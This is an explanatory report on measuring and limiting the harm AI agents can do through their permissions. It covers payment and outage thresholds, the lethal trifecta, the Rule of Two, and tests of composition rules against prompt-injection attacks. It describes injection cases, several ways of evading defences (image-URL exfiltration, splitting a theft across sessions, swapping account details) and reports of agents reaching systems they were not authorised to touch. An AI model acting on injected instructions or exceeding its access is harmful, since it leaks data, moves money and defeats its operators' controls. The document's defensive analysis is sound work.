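The basic measures for money are the most the agent can pay at once, the most it can pay in a day, and whether anyone can recall a payment. The first two already appear in European rules on instant bank transfers. According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' summary, *New Regulation on Instant Credit Transfers*, banks must let customers set a maximum per day or per transaction on request. Customers can change the maximum at any time before they order a payment. If an agent's login also allows this, the agent could raise the maximum before paying, so a firm using the agent shouldn't count the maximum as a limit.

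These limits matter more than they used to. According to Finance Magnates' *Europe's Banks Brace for 24/7 Transfers*, the original scheme for instant euro transfers capped them at €100,000, but banks must now handle virtually any amount.

Under the same rules, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account if the bank has no confirmation within ten seconds that the money has arrived, according to Lexgo's *Publication in the Official Journal of the European Union of the regulation*. Once the money arrives, getting it back usually depends on the recipient or a court, so a person who reviews transfers after the agent sends them will almost always be too late to stop them.

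A firm can subtract the money it expects to recover. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a formula for this:

remaining exposure = (activation × reach) − (effectiveness × containment)

Activation is how much of its reach the agent could use in a given situation, and effectiveness is how well the safeguards work in that situation. Suppose the agent could use all of set B's $5,000 daily limit and the firm could normally recover $3,000, leaving an exposure of $2,000. If an attack makes recovery half as effective, the exposure rises to $3,500. Holders of this view use the formula only for reversible harms and never subtract one kind of harm from another, so $3,000 of recovered refunds can't cancel out any leaked files.

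The European Commission is stricter and has firms ignore recoveries when they calculate the economic impact of an incident. A firm could record its losses both before and after recoveries, since the first figure shows how much cash it would need while it waits to recover the money.

Daily limits also add up if nobody withdraws the permission. At $5,000 a day, set B allows $150,000 of refunds in 30 days. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* reports that Mastercard, Visa and Google have enabled agents to make purchases, but that sellers haven't necessarily restricted what those agents can do. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, tells IT Brew that people will open up permissions to solve one problem and then forget to restrict them again. He expects that banks and other providers will have to build in controls, such as permissions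 that expire automatically. If a permission had an expiry date, a firm could also state the most an agent can pay before it expires.

### Communications

For communications, a firm can count how many people the agent can write to and record in whose name it writes. Nobody can unsend a message, so a limit has to apply before the agent sends it. A correction may help, but some recipients will already have acted on the first message.

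There doesn't seem to be a standard scale for this kind of harm. The nearest is the European Commission's test for damage to a financial firm's reputation. An incident meets the test if the media report it, different clients complain repeatedly, or the firm is likely to miss regulatory requirements or lose enough clients to affect its business materially.

Most of these signs appear only after an incident, so a firm comparing permissions has to guess which of them a message could cause. The number of recipients can be a misleading guide to them, because one email to a journalist may lead to press coverage while 400 emails to staff may lead to none. It is therefore better to count staff, customers and the general public separately.

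The sender's name affects what recipients will do. If a message from the firm's official address promises a discount, customers will reasonably expect to get it. A message to staff in the finance director's name might persuade someone to pay a fake invoice. Set C lets the agent write only to staff. This removes the first danger but not the second, unless the mail system also prevents the agent from using another person's name.

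### Infrastructure

The harm from an outage depends on the share of users it affects and how long the service takes to restore. The European Commission sets thresholds for both. An incident crosses the threshold for users if it affects more than 10% of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 of them. It crosses the threshold for duration if it lasts more than 24 hours, or if it causes more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions. If a firm with 50,000 customers divided its service into ten equal cells, the failure of one cell would affect 5,000 customers, which is exactly 10% and so does not cross the threshold for users. The failure of two cells would cross it.

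The rules for timing an incident are useful for agents, whose mistakes can go unnoticed. The firm measures the duration from when the incident occurred, if it can establish that from its logs, rather than from when somebody noticed it. If an agent damages a database on Friday evening and staff discover it on Monday morning, the incident has already lasted more than 24 hours. Downtime ends only when the service is back to its previous level and the firm has caught up on any delayed work.

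Restoration time depends heavily on whether the backups are in the same failure domain as the live system. Under set A they are, so all 50,000 customers could lose the service and the firm might never recover the data. If the firm moved the backups to an account that the agent can't reach, it might need six hours to restore the service and lose only the changes since the last backup. Six hours is still over the two-hour threshold, but the agent could no longer permanently destroy the backed-up data. This would reduce the blast radius without changing the agent's permissions for the live database.

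### Comparing the three sets by dominance

The table below shows these measures for the three permission sets, assuming the agent can still reach the backups under set A.

| Kind of harm | Measure | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Staff accounts it can disable | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts | Can grant further access | No | No | No |
| Data | Files it can read in a day | 50,000 | 200 | 50,000 |
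| Data | Files it can destroy | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Data | Files it can email outside the firm in a day | 50,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Money | Largest refund | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Money | Most refunds in a day | No limit | $5,000 | $0 |
| Communications | People outside the firm it can email | Anyone | Customers with open tickets | None |
| Communications | Staff it can email | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Infrastructure | Customers who could lose service | 100% | 0% | 0% |
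| Infrastructure | Time to restore service | Possibly never | No outage | No outage |

One permission set dominates another if it allows at least as much harm of every kind and more of at least one. Set A dominates both B and C. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because the agent can read far more data under C but can pay out money only under B.

Because A dominates B and C, it will come out above them whatever weights a firm uses, as long as the firm gives every row a positive weight and adds up the results. The firm therefore only needs to argue about weights when neither of two sets dominates the other.

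Unlike set inclusion, dominance is also unaffected by trivial permissions. If the agent can read the canteen menu under C but not under A, A still dominates C, because reading the menu does no harm of any kind.

Still, the more measures a firm uses, the less often one permission set will dominate another, and the fewer pairs the firm can rank. Suppose two sets differ on every measure, and each is equally likely to be worse on any of them, independently of the rest. With d measures, the chance that one set dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, which is about 6% with five measures and 0.1% with the eleven in the table. Dominance should be more common in practice, because an administrator's login tends to give an agent more of everything.

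The firm can sometimes create a ranking by editing the sets. Suppose it caps C at 200 files a day. C is then worse than B only in the row for emailing staff. If the firm also lets the agent email staff under B, B dominates C. The ranking doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job under the edited sets.

### Setting a limit for each kind

When neither set dominates, a firm can still compare each one with fixed limits. For example, it might adopt these:

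| Measure | Limit | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts disabled | 10 | Over | Within | Within |
| Files read in a day | 1,000 | Over | Within | Over |
| Files destroyed | 0 | Over | Within | Within |
| Refunds in a day | $10,000 | Over | Within | Within |
| People emailed outside the firm | Customers with open tickets | Over | Within | Within |
| Customers who lose service | 10% | Over | Within | Within |

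Only B passes, so the firm can choose B without weighing files against dollars. Different limits could reverse the result. If the files contained only names and business addresses, the firm might allow the agent to read all 50,000. If the firm were also short of cash and lowered the refund limit to $1,000, C would pass and B would fail.

If both sets pass, the firm can pick the more useful one. If both fail, it can often tighten one, for instance by capping C at 1,000 files a day.

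Different people can set the limits for different kinds of harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's proposed scheme, the treasury sets the limit for money, the security or privacy office for data, and the compliance department for breaches. The treasury can ask how much the firm could lose in a day and still pay its bills, without having to assess privacy. Only a risk committee or the board may trade one kind of harm for another. The board, the lawyers or a regulator sets the limits on irreversible catastrophes, and nobody may trade those limits away.

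Limits can give odd results when an agent's permissions are close to them. An agent that could disable 10 accounts, read 1,000 files, pay out $10,000 and cut off 10% of customers would be within every limit in the table. One that could read 1,001 files and do nothing else would fail. Almost anyone would consider the first agent more dangerous. Limits show which permission sets a firm finds acceptable, but a firm that uses them to rank sets will sometimes get the order wrong.

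Repeated small incidents can also each stay under a limit. The European Commission deals with this by combining incidents that have the same apparent root cause and happen at least twice within six months. If two such outages each affect 3,000 of 50,000 customers, and no customer is affected twice, the total is 12%, which is over the 10% threshold.

### Whether the weights come back anyway

The main objection to separate measures is that the firm still has to decide, and any decision implies weights for the different harms. A firm that chooses B over C has accepted the risk of losing $5,000 a day to avoid letting an agent read 50,000 files. Critics would rather the firm stated its weights openly, so that others could challenge them.

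Nagaraj and Lee's own calculations give this objection some support. In their example, raising the data limit by one unit would save 0.48 units of safeguard costs, and raising the compliance limit by one unit would save 0.30. Someone could infer that the firm considers a unit of data exposure 1.6 times as bad as a unit of compliance breach. The savings follow from the formula

saving = cost of the safeguard / (its effectiveness × the limit),

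so a limit half as large makes the implied price twice as high. Whoever chooses the limit also chooses the price, perhaps without realising it.

This inference is fair only if the firm knew the prices and was free to choose other limits. If the law fixes the compliance limit, the price reflects the law, not the firm's values. Nagaraj and Lee would show the risk committee which limits have high prices. The committee could then see the exchange rate, which comes from the calculation, so nobody has to invent it at the start.

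Supporters of this view also distinguish harms that no benefit can justify from harms that only a large benefit can justify. In the earlier example, losing the production database had an expected cost of $2,500 a year. If the permission to delete it saves $3,000 a year in administrators' time, a firm that compares the two amounts will keep the permission. A firm with a limit of zero files destroyed will remove it, however much time it saves. No finite weight on destroyed files can guarantee this result, because a large enough benefit will always outweigh it.

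Some other methods weight the harms implicitly. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), a system's overall level is the highest of its ratings for disclosure, alteration and loss of access. NIST's reason is that a failure in one usually affects the others. If a firm rated A high on all three and C high only on disclosure, both would be high-impact, so A's two extra high ratings would not change its overall level.

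The European Commission instead counts how many thresholds an incident crosses, and an incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses at least two. A loss of €100,001 therefore counts as much as an outage that affects every client. Malicious access that could lead to data losses is enough without a second threshold, which in effect gives it double weight.

Fixed limits probably settle most choices, because firms can usually trim a permission set until it passes, but Nagaraj and Lee have no data on how often this works. Trimming fails when the job needs more than a limit allows. For example, an assistant that looks for fraud across the whole customer base may have to read all 50,000 files. If the only alternative is an assistant that exceeds the limit on payments, somebody has to decide which limit to relax, which requires weighing files against dollars.

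## Whether to judge single actions or combinations

An agent's blast radius can be measured as the harm its worst single action could do, or as the harm it could do with several actions in a row. Single actions are easier to define and test, but a lot of harm requires repeating one permitted action many times or combining two that do damage only together.

### The same action many times

Sets A and B both cap a single refund at $500. But under set A, if the agent sends every customer one $500 refund, the firm loses $25 million, as much as the assumed cost of losing the production database. At one refund a second, this takes about 14 hours. Set B also caps total refunds at $5,000 a day, so the same loss would take more than 13 years.

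A measure of single actions can even rank two sets in the wrong order. If the firm lowers the cap in set A to $50 but still sets no daily limit, the largest refund under set A is a tenth of the largest under set B. But refunding every customer $50 would cost $2.5 million.

The daily limit has to cover all the agents together. If the firm runs ten copies of the assistant and each has its own $5,000 limit, they can pay out $50,000 a day. A limit that resets at midnight lets an agent pay $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this. The payment system also has to refuse any refund that would exceed the limit, not just report it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that rate limits and alarms designed for human activity may react too slowly to an agent.

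A manager who approves refunds one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, so a limit is still needed. *Bounded Agents* therefore combines approvals with a budget. In one of Muruaga's tests, the software blocks an agent that attempts three transfers with a budget of two.

Limits get in the way of unusual but legitimate work. After a product recall, a company might owe 300 customers $500 each, and the agent would have to stop after paying ten of them. Someone other than the agent should raise the limit for the day.

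### Two permitted actions that do harm together

Reading a customer's file harms nobody if the agent doesn't share the contents, and an email with nothing confidential in it is usually a nuisance at worst. An agent that can both read files and send emails can leak the files. Under set C, the agent can't email any of its 50,000 files outside the firm, but under set B it can send up to 200 files a day to the wrong customers.

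Adding up the harm of each action doesn't reveal this, because the reading adds nothing to the total. A budget can therefore limit repeated actions and still miss a dangerous combination. To include combinations, the firm would have to replace H(a), the harm of one action, with H(a₁, …, aₙ), the harm of a sequence, and find the worst sequence the agent could complete before someone next makes a decision.

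Combinations are much harder to test than single actions. A firm can try a single forbidden action and see whether the system refuses it, but 100 tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to check. Tool developers may not foresee these combinations. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work, and the tools may belong to different organisations.

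Someone who prefers to judge single actions could reply that each action should be rated as if it happened at the worst possible moment. An email to an outsider would then count as a leak of every file the agent might have read beforehand. This rating is right for the worst case, but a routine reply about a late parcel would get the same one. If the firm required approval for any action with a high rating, a manager would have to approve every email to an outsider.

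### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Several authors avoid the measurement problem by forbidding certain combinations outright. The best-known rule comes from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* notes that analysts don't all agree on which three properties belong in the trifecta.

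A language model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from an attacker's, so the firm should assume that anyone who can put text in front of the model can choose its actions. For this kind of theft, an attacker needs a way to put text in front of the model, something to steal, and a way to get it out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing.

A single tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public reports filed by strangers, read private code, and publish changes containing that code. The means of sending data out can also be easy to overlook. An agent can leak stolen data by putting it in the web address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks.

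Willison doesn't trust filters to stop the malicious text. He says vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who opened 50 tickets would have a 92% chance of at least one success. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In another post, Willison (2025) says the easiest of the three capabilities to remove is generally the ability to send data out.

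The lethal trifecta covers only the theft of data. If the firm removed email from set A, the agent would no longer have all three capabilities, but a malicious ticket could still make it delete the production database, because deletion needs no outside channel.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by widening the third capability. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following in one session:

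- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a database, disabling an account or issuing a refund. An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule is named after a guideline that the developers of the Chromium browser adopted in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that they allow code to have at most two of three features: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

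In Meta's example, an email assistant obeys a spam message and forwards the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, giving it no sensitive data, or requiring a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. It could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets that access.

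The two rules give the following results for the support assistant, assuming that it reads customers' tickets under every set and that the firm's staff count as trusted recipients.

| Permissions | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| Set A without email | Allowed | Needs supervision |
| Set A with only trusted text to read | Allowed | Allowed |
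| Set B | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| Set C | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row is a problem for using these rules to measure blast radius. An agent that reads only trusted text can still mistake the live database for a test copy and delete it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

Willison at first praised the Rule of Two, but in the Hacker News discussion *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe. An agent without access to private data could still do harm if a stranger's message made it post false claims on the firm's website. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

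Much also depends on what counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent can read tickets and issue refunds but can't open any customer files. If the firm treats the payment system as sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If "sensitive" means only confidential data, the same agent can issue refunds without it.

### Guidance from SANS and AWS

In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reported on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse and three other AWS specialists, and by Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They use the same three capabilities as Willison and advise firms not to let any one component have all three. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse says that such designs substantially reduce the risk.

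Dividing the capabilities among several components works only if the firm also controls what they pass to one another. Suppose one agent reads tickets, a second opens customer files and a third sends email. If the first copies a thief's instructions into its request to the second, and the second passes the file to the third, the theft succeeds even though no single agent has all three capabilities.

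Besides this rule, the guidance recommends software that refuses every tool call by default and allows one only after checking what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most critical pattern for securing agents. They also recommend having a person approve high-impact actions and keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. The backups would help recover from deletion, which the three capabilities don't cover.

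AWS has a commercial interest here. Rittenhouse's post recommends several AWS products, and SANS Institute's *SEC536* marks AWS's session at the related event as sponsored by AWS. But following the advice to check single actions as well as combinations doesn't require buying those products.

### When the job needs the combination

A support assistant has to read messages from strangers, look up their files and write back. Set B therefore fails both rules, although it was the only set within all the limits in the earlier example. Set C passes, but an assistant with it can't answer a customer.

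The security company Sophos argues that the most useful agents have all three capabilities, so firms should focus on reducing the blast radius instead of insisting on "pattern purity". This seems right for the support assistant, because the lethal trifecta puts sets A and B in the same category even though a thief could get 50,000 files through one and at most 200 a day through the other. The rules still help the firm decide where to look first, since the number of files matters because the assistant can both read and send.

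### Muruaga's composition rules

A firm can also let an agent hold two permissions but stop it from using both in the same session. In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model sorts each tool into a class of action, such as reading, writing, deleting or sending something outside. It records the classes the agent has used and keeps a list of forbidden pairs. Before every action, it checks whether the action would complete a pair on the list.

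Sorting the tools into classes keeps the list of pairs short. Muruaga sorted an office assistant's 32 tools into eight classes, which make 28 pairs instead of the 496 that the individual tools would make. He forbade seven of the 28.

He proves that if each forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions, no series of permitted actions can produce it. Suppose a theft requires the agent to read a file and send a message outside. The software records whichever action the agent takes first, then refuses the other.

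An attacker might avoid the forbidden pairs by having the agent take extra steps. For example, the agent could read a confidential document, copy it into another document and send that document to someone inside the firm. Muruaga therefore also forbids certain ordered sequences of three or more actions. The software searches the whole history of the session for these sequences, so the agent can't hide one by doing harmless things between the steps.

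The guarantee holds only if the list is complete, the list stays the same during the session, and the software checks actions one at a time. If it checked actions from two sub-agents at the same time, it could let one read while the other sent, because neither action would be on the record yet.

If reading and sending outside are a forbidden pair, the support assistant can't look up a customer's order and then reply. Muruaga allows an exception when the person who starts the session declares a task that needs both, but his proof then doesn't cover that pair, the one a thief would use. Forbidden sequences have no such exceptions. Finer classes would also help, for example by separating the file of the customer who wrote the ticket from other customers' files.

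### What the tests found

Muruaga first used InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 simulated attacks, of which 544 try to steal data and 510 try to do direct harm. The test supplies the agent's earlier steps, and the software then either blocks or allows the attacker's tool, so no live model takes part.

| Forbidden pairs | Data theft that succeeded | Direct harm that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
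| None | 100% | 100% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |
| Complete list minus one pair | 39.9% | 82.0% |

The remaining 60.4% are attacks that need only one permitted action, so a list of forbidden pairs can't stop them. Muruaga's list had eight pairs, and leaving out one of them let through about 217 of the 544 thefts, as the last row shows.

A wrong label can let through as many attacks as a missing rule. In a second collection, with 400 attack tools, the complete list stopped all 200 attacks meant to disrupt something but only 140 of the 200 meant to go unnoticed. The other 60 used two kinds of tool for exporting data, which had been put in the class for writing. Muruaga says the existing rules would have stopped these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly.

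He then tested live agents with AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Each of the 609 cases combined an ordinary task with an attack. He inserted the attacker's tool call himself, after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the test didn't depend on whether the model fell for the attack.

| Kind of attack | Success without defence | Success with Muruaga's software |
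|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the test | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The composition rules account for most of the reduction in the first row but not for the reductions in the other two, which came from a separate check that compares each action with the declared task. If the user asked for a summary of some messages, the software would refuse to delete a file. This check judges actions one at a time, so the best results against destruction in these tests came from judging single actions.

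Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In fourteen, the attacker wanted the same class of action as the user, such as adding an event to a calendar. The other four deleted files, which was possible because Muruaga had not forbidden combining reading with deleting. He could forbid that combination, but doing so would also stop an agent from reading a file to check that it was safe to delete before deleting it.

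The protection also lowered the agents' task completion rate. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused those actions. With simulated approval, it fell from 96.2% to 86.7% in office work and hardly changed in travel. These results reflect all of Muruaga's checks together, so they don't show how much the composition rules alone lowered the rate.

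Muruaga also compared his software with Progent, a system that checks tool calls against written policies. Both stopped every attack when Progent's policies were written by hand, and Progent's agents had a task completion rate 1.6 points higher on average. A firm might therefore get the same protection from good policies on individual tools. However, the comparison had only two runs for each group of tasks, and Muruaga hasn't published the files behind Progent's results.

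All the composition rules apply to one session at a time. Muruaga designed 24 attacks against his own software, and the one that succeeded split the theft between two sessions, reading the data in the first and sending it in the second. An agent that keeps notes from one day to the next could split a theft this way, because the record of its actions starts empty in each session.

*Bounded Agents* is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the rules and designed some of the attacks. Its benchmarks are synthetic, and it reports no results from a firm using the software. The 0% theft figure is good evidence that the rules work when the list is right, but it doesn't show how often a firm would get the list right.

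### Checking the details of an action

Neither a forbidden pair nor a limit on tools stops an attack that uses the expected tool with the wrong details. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to read a file and make a payment. An attacker's message tells it to pay into a different account, so the agent uses the right tools in the right order and only the account number is wrong.

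*ToolFence* deals with this by tying each important detail to a source. Before the payment goes through, software checks that the account number came from the file the user meant and not from the attacker's message.

The firm could use the same idea to make set B safer while still letting the agent reply to customers. It could start a new session for each ticket, let the agent open only the file of the customer named on it, and take the reply address from the firm's records instead of the ticket. If a thief then opened a ticket in another customer's name, the agent could email that customer's file only to that customer.

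## Whether permissions really limit the harm

All the measures so far treat a permission set as an upper limit on harm. Under set C, the agent can't issue refunds, so its largest possible refund is $0. But it can email all 400 staff, some of whom can issue refunds. If it wrongly tells one of them that a customer is owed $500, and that person pays, the agent has caused a $500 loss.

### Acting through others

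Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs by permitted means. In their example, only Alice has permission to read a password file. If she sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, and nobody has broken the system's rules.

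Miller and Shapiro's point about programs also applies to people. Under set C, the agent is like Bob when a colleague pays a refund for it, and like Alice when an employee who may not open customers' files asks it to send one. Unless something checks who is asking, all 400 staff can get all 50,000 files through the agent.

A firm can look up permissions, but authority also depends on how everyone else behaves. The cautious approach is to assume that anyone who could act for the agent will do so. Miller and Shapiro note that such a limit can reliably rule out an effect but cannot confirm that the agent could cause it. For set C, the limit rules out almost nothing, because an administrator also reads email and could delete the production database if a message asked for it. Set C then has the same worst case as set A, which makes the comparison useless.

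A tighter limit on the harm takes into account how some of the other programs behave. Suppose the payment system rejects any refund that doesn't match a returned parcel in the warehouse records. The agent then can't get an unjustified refund by persuading a colleague to issue one. Miller and Shapiro criticise decades of security research for leaving out programs like this. Researchers assumed that every program was hostile, and so "proved" that some systems couldn't enforce policies that programmers were already enforcing on them. The tighter limit holds only if the check works, so the firm has to test the payment system as well as the agent.

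How a program receives its work also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. cp receives the file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. cat can receive files that are already open, so it could do its job without access to anything else. A support assistant given a ticket number and a login for the customer database is in the same position as cp. If the ticket system opened the one relevant file and passed it on, the assistant wouldn't need the login.

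### Whether a permission can ever leak

Permissions also change, and an agent may be able to give itself new ones, like O'Hara in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether software can tell in advance if this could happen.

They describe a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then follows a fixed list of steps, such as adding a right, removing one, or creating a new user. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no series of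 commands can leak it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no single method can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether the table is safe for a given right. They did this by showing that a permission table can act as a computer. In their example, four users stand for four cells of the computer's memory, and each user owns the next. Each has a right over itself that represents the symbol in that cell. One of them also has a right, q, which marks the computer's position and current state. A single command carries out a single step:

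| User | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, p |
| 2 | X, q | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

The command checks that user 2 has X and q, removes both, and gives user 2 the right Y. It then gives user 1 the right p, which marks the new position and state. The right "end" marks the last user so far. With suitable commands, such a table can imitate any computer program, and one right appears only if the program finishes. A method that could always predict whether that right will leak could therefore also predict whether any given program will finish, which Turing proved impossible.

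Shi and colleagues used Turing's result to argue that nobody can always predict an agent's behaviour. Measuring reach was meant to make such predictions unnecessary. But Harrison and colleagues' proof concerns only permissions, so it would apply even if the firm knew nothing about the model and assumed the worst.

Harrison and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out deciding whether a particular system is safe. Miller and Shapiro complain that others misread the paper as saying the question is never decidable, and cite at least three systems for which it is. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one such system in the same year as the original proof, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*.

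| Type of system | Can one method always decide? |
|---|---|
| Any set of commands | No |
| No commands that create users or objects | Yes, but it probably takes exponential time |
| Only one step in each command | Yes |
| Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The second row matters because every real computer can hold only a limited number of accounts and files, which makes the question decidable in principle, though not necessarily in practice. The third row is of little use to a firm because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

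A firm usually wants to know whether a particular agent could ever delete a particular database. This is narrower than the question in the 1976 paper, which is whether a right such as deletion could turn up anywhere new. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that the narrower question is also undecidable in general. They also found an error in the original proof for one-step commands, which several textbooks had reproduced, but the conclusion in the table still holds. They prefer to compare each later table of permissions with the starting one, because under the original definition a firm that withdrew a permission and later restored it would have leaked it.

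None of this affects a tool that computes reach from today's permissions, because a search through a fixed graph always ends. But a tool sold as showing everything an agent could ever reach, on any system, must sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all. A vendor can instead limit the tool to restricted kinds of system, or design it to overestimate reach. For example, the tool could treat an agent that can edit an access policy as if the agent already had every permission the policy could grant. The firm can then trust the tool when it rules out access, but has to investigate any access it reports as possible.

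It is simpler to keep agents from changing permissions. None of the three permission sets lets the agent create accounts or grant access, so its permissions stay the same unless someone else changes them.

### How reach depends on the model

Banks have a similar problem with credit lines. A customer who has borrowed $40,000 of a possible $100,000 may borrow much of the rest shortly before going bankrupt. Banks therefore count a share of the unused $60,000 as exposure and call this share the credit conversion factor.

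Nagaraj and Lee propose a capability conversion factor for agents, which converts dormant permissions, unused tools and ways of gaining extra privileges into exposure. They expect the factor to be highest during an attack. Suppose the agent in set C can open 50,000 files but normally opens 300 a week, leaving 49,700 unopened. If the calculation works as it does for a credit line, a factor of 0.1 gives an exposure of 300 + 0.1 × 49,700 = 5,270 files, and a factor of 1 gives all 50,000.

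Setting the factor to 1 gives the worst case, and the permission set is then still an upper limit on the harm. The limit fails when there is an unlisted route that only a capable model can use. In the earlier example, a script in a shared folder contained the key to the backup store. Of three models with the same permission set on paper, one might never open the script, another might open it without recognising the key, and a third might use the key to delete the backups.

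In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a group of agents, exposure during an attack can be larger than the reach the firm recorded. This is because the weight on an agent's reach has no upper limit, while the weight on safeguards can't exceed 1.

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had reached outside systems they weren't authorised to touch.

A firm therefore can't assume that if its agent's permissions haven't changed, its reach hasn't either. The firm knows when it has changed a role or a tool, but a supplier may replace the model without the firm changing anything.

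Removing a permission is still worthwhile. In their last chapter, Nagaraj and Lee model an arms race in which attackers and defenders both have improving AI. Defenders have to keep improving their monitoring to match the attackers, but a dangerous action they make impossible stays impossible however capable the attackers become. In the model, growing capability can also create new dangerous actions, which defenders then have to find and remove.

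### Agents that share a model

Suppose the firm uses ten agents and gives each one access to 5,000 customers, much as it might divide a service into ten cells. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, the chance that all ten do so is 1 in 10²⁰. If instead the agents fail only when a trick that works on all ten appears, and the chance of that is 1% a year, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 100. Both cases affect an average of 500 customers a year, so expected harm doesn't show the difference.

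Each agent's permissions still limit that agent. But one cause can now affect all 50,000 customers, so the firm has to add up the ten blast radii instead of looking at the largest.

In their second chapter, Nagaraj and Lee write the harm from agent k as

L_k = a_k × M × B + ξ_k

B is 1 if a weakness in the shared model causes trouble and 0 if it doesn't. M is the harm this does to a typical agent, and a_k adjusts it for how exposed agent k is. The last term, ξ_k, is harm from the agent's own unrelated mistakes. With enough agents, the unrelated mistakes average out, but B has the same value for every agent and so never does. If B has a chance p of being 1, the average harm per agent in the worst share s of cases approaches

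M × p / s + the average of ξ,

as long as p is no larger than s and the a_k average 1. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more doesn't help.

Suppose M is $10,000, p is 1% a year, and unrelated mistakes cost an average of $500 per agent. The last column of the table is for a firm that runs half its agents on a second model, which has an independent 1% chance of trouble.

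| Average loss per agent over | No shared weakness | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | $500 | $600 | $600 |
| The worst 5% of years | $500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| The worst 1% of years | $500 | $10,500 | $5,550 |

Adding a second model doesn't change the loss over the worst 5% of years, because trouble is half as bad but about twice as frequent. Over the worst 1%, it cuts the loss by nearly half, because the two models rarely have trouble in the same year. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any one model, and these figures support that for a firm worried mainly about extreme losses.

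They also simulated the reserve a firm would need to cover losses at the 99% level. It was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents running the same model. They say the last group gets essentially no benefit from spreading the risk, but the reserve per agent in their simulation still falls by about two thirds. These numbers are also illustrative. The argument shows that shared weaknesses don't average out, but it doesn't establish how often one trick works on agents with different instructions and tools.

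Separating agents into isolated groups also protects less against an attacker than against an accident. Suppose each compromised agent would, on average, pass the problem on to two others. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, an outbreak that takes hold in a very large fleet reaches about 80% of it. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups reduces this to about 20% of the fleet, but only if the problem starts in a single group. An attacker who gets into all four can still reach about 80%.

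Running agents on different models doesn't guarantee that they will fail separately, either. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if agents follow one another's behaviour more closely under stress, they share a risk that doesn't average out, even if every agent runs on a different model. A firm that uses several suppliers therefore also has to look at how much its agents rely on one another.

### Measuring the enforced boundary

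Many of these problems are less serious if the firm measures what its systems block instead of what its policy forbids. Jarmak makes a similar distinction about human review. A system may record a reviewer's rejection without stopping the agent from acting. The review limits harm only if software blocks the action until the reviewer approves it.

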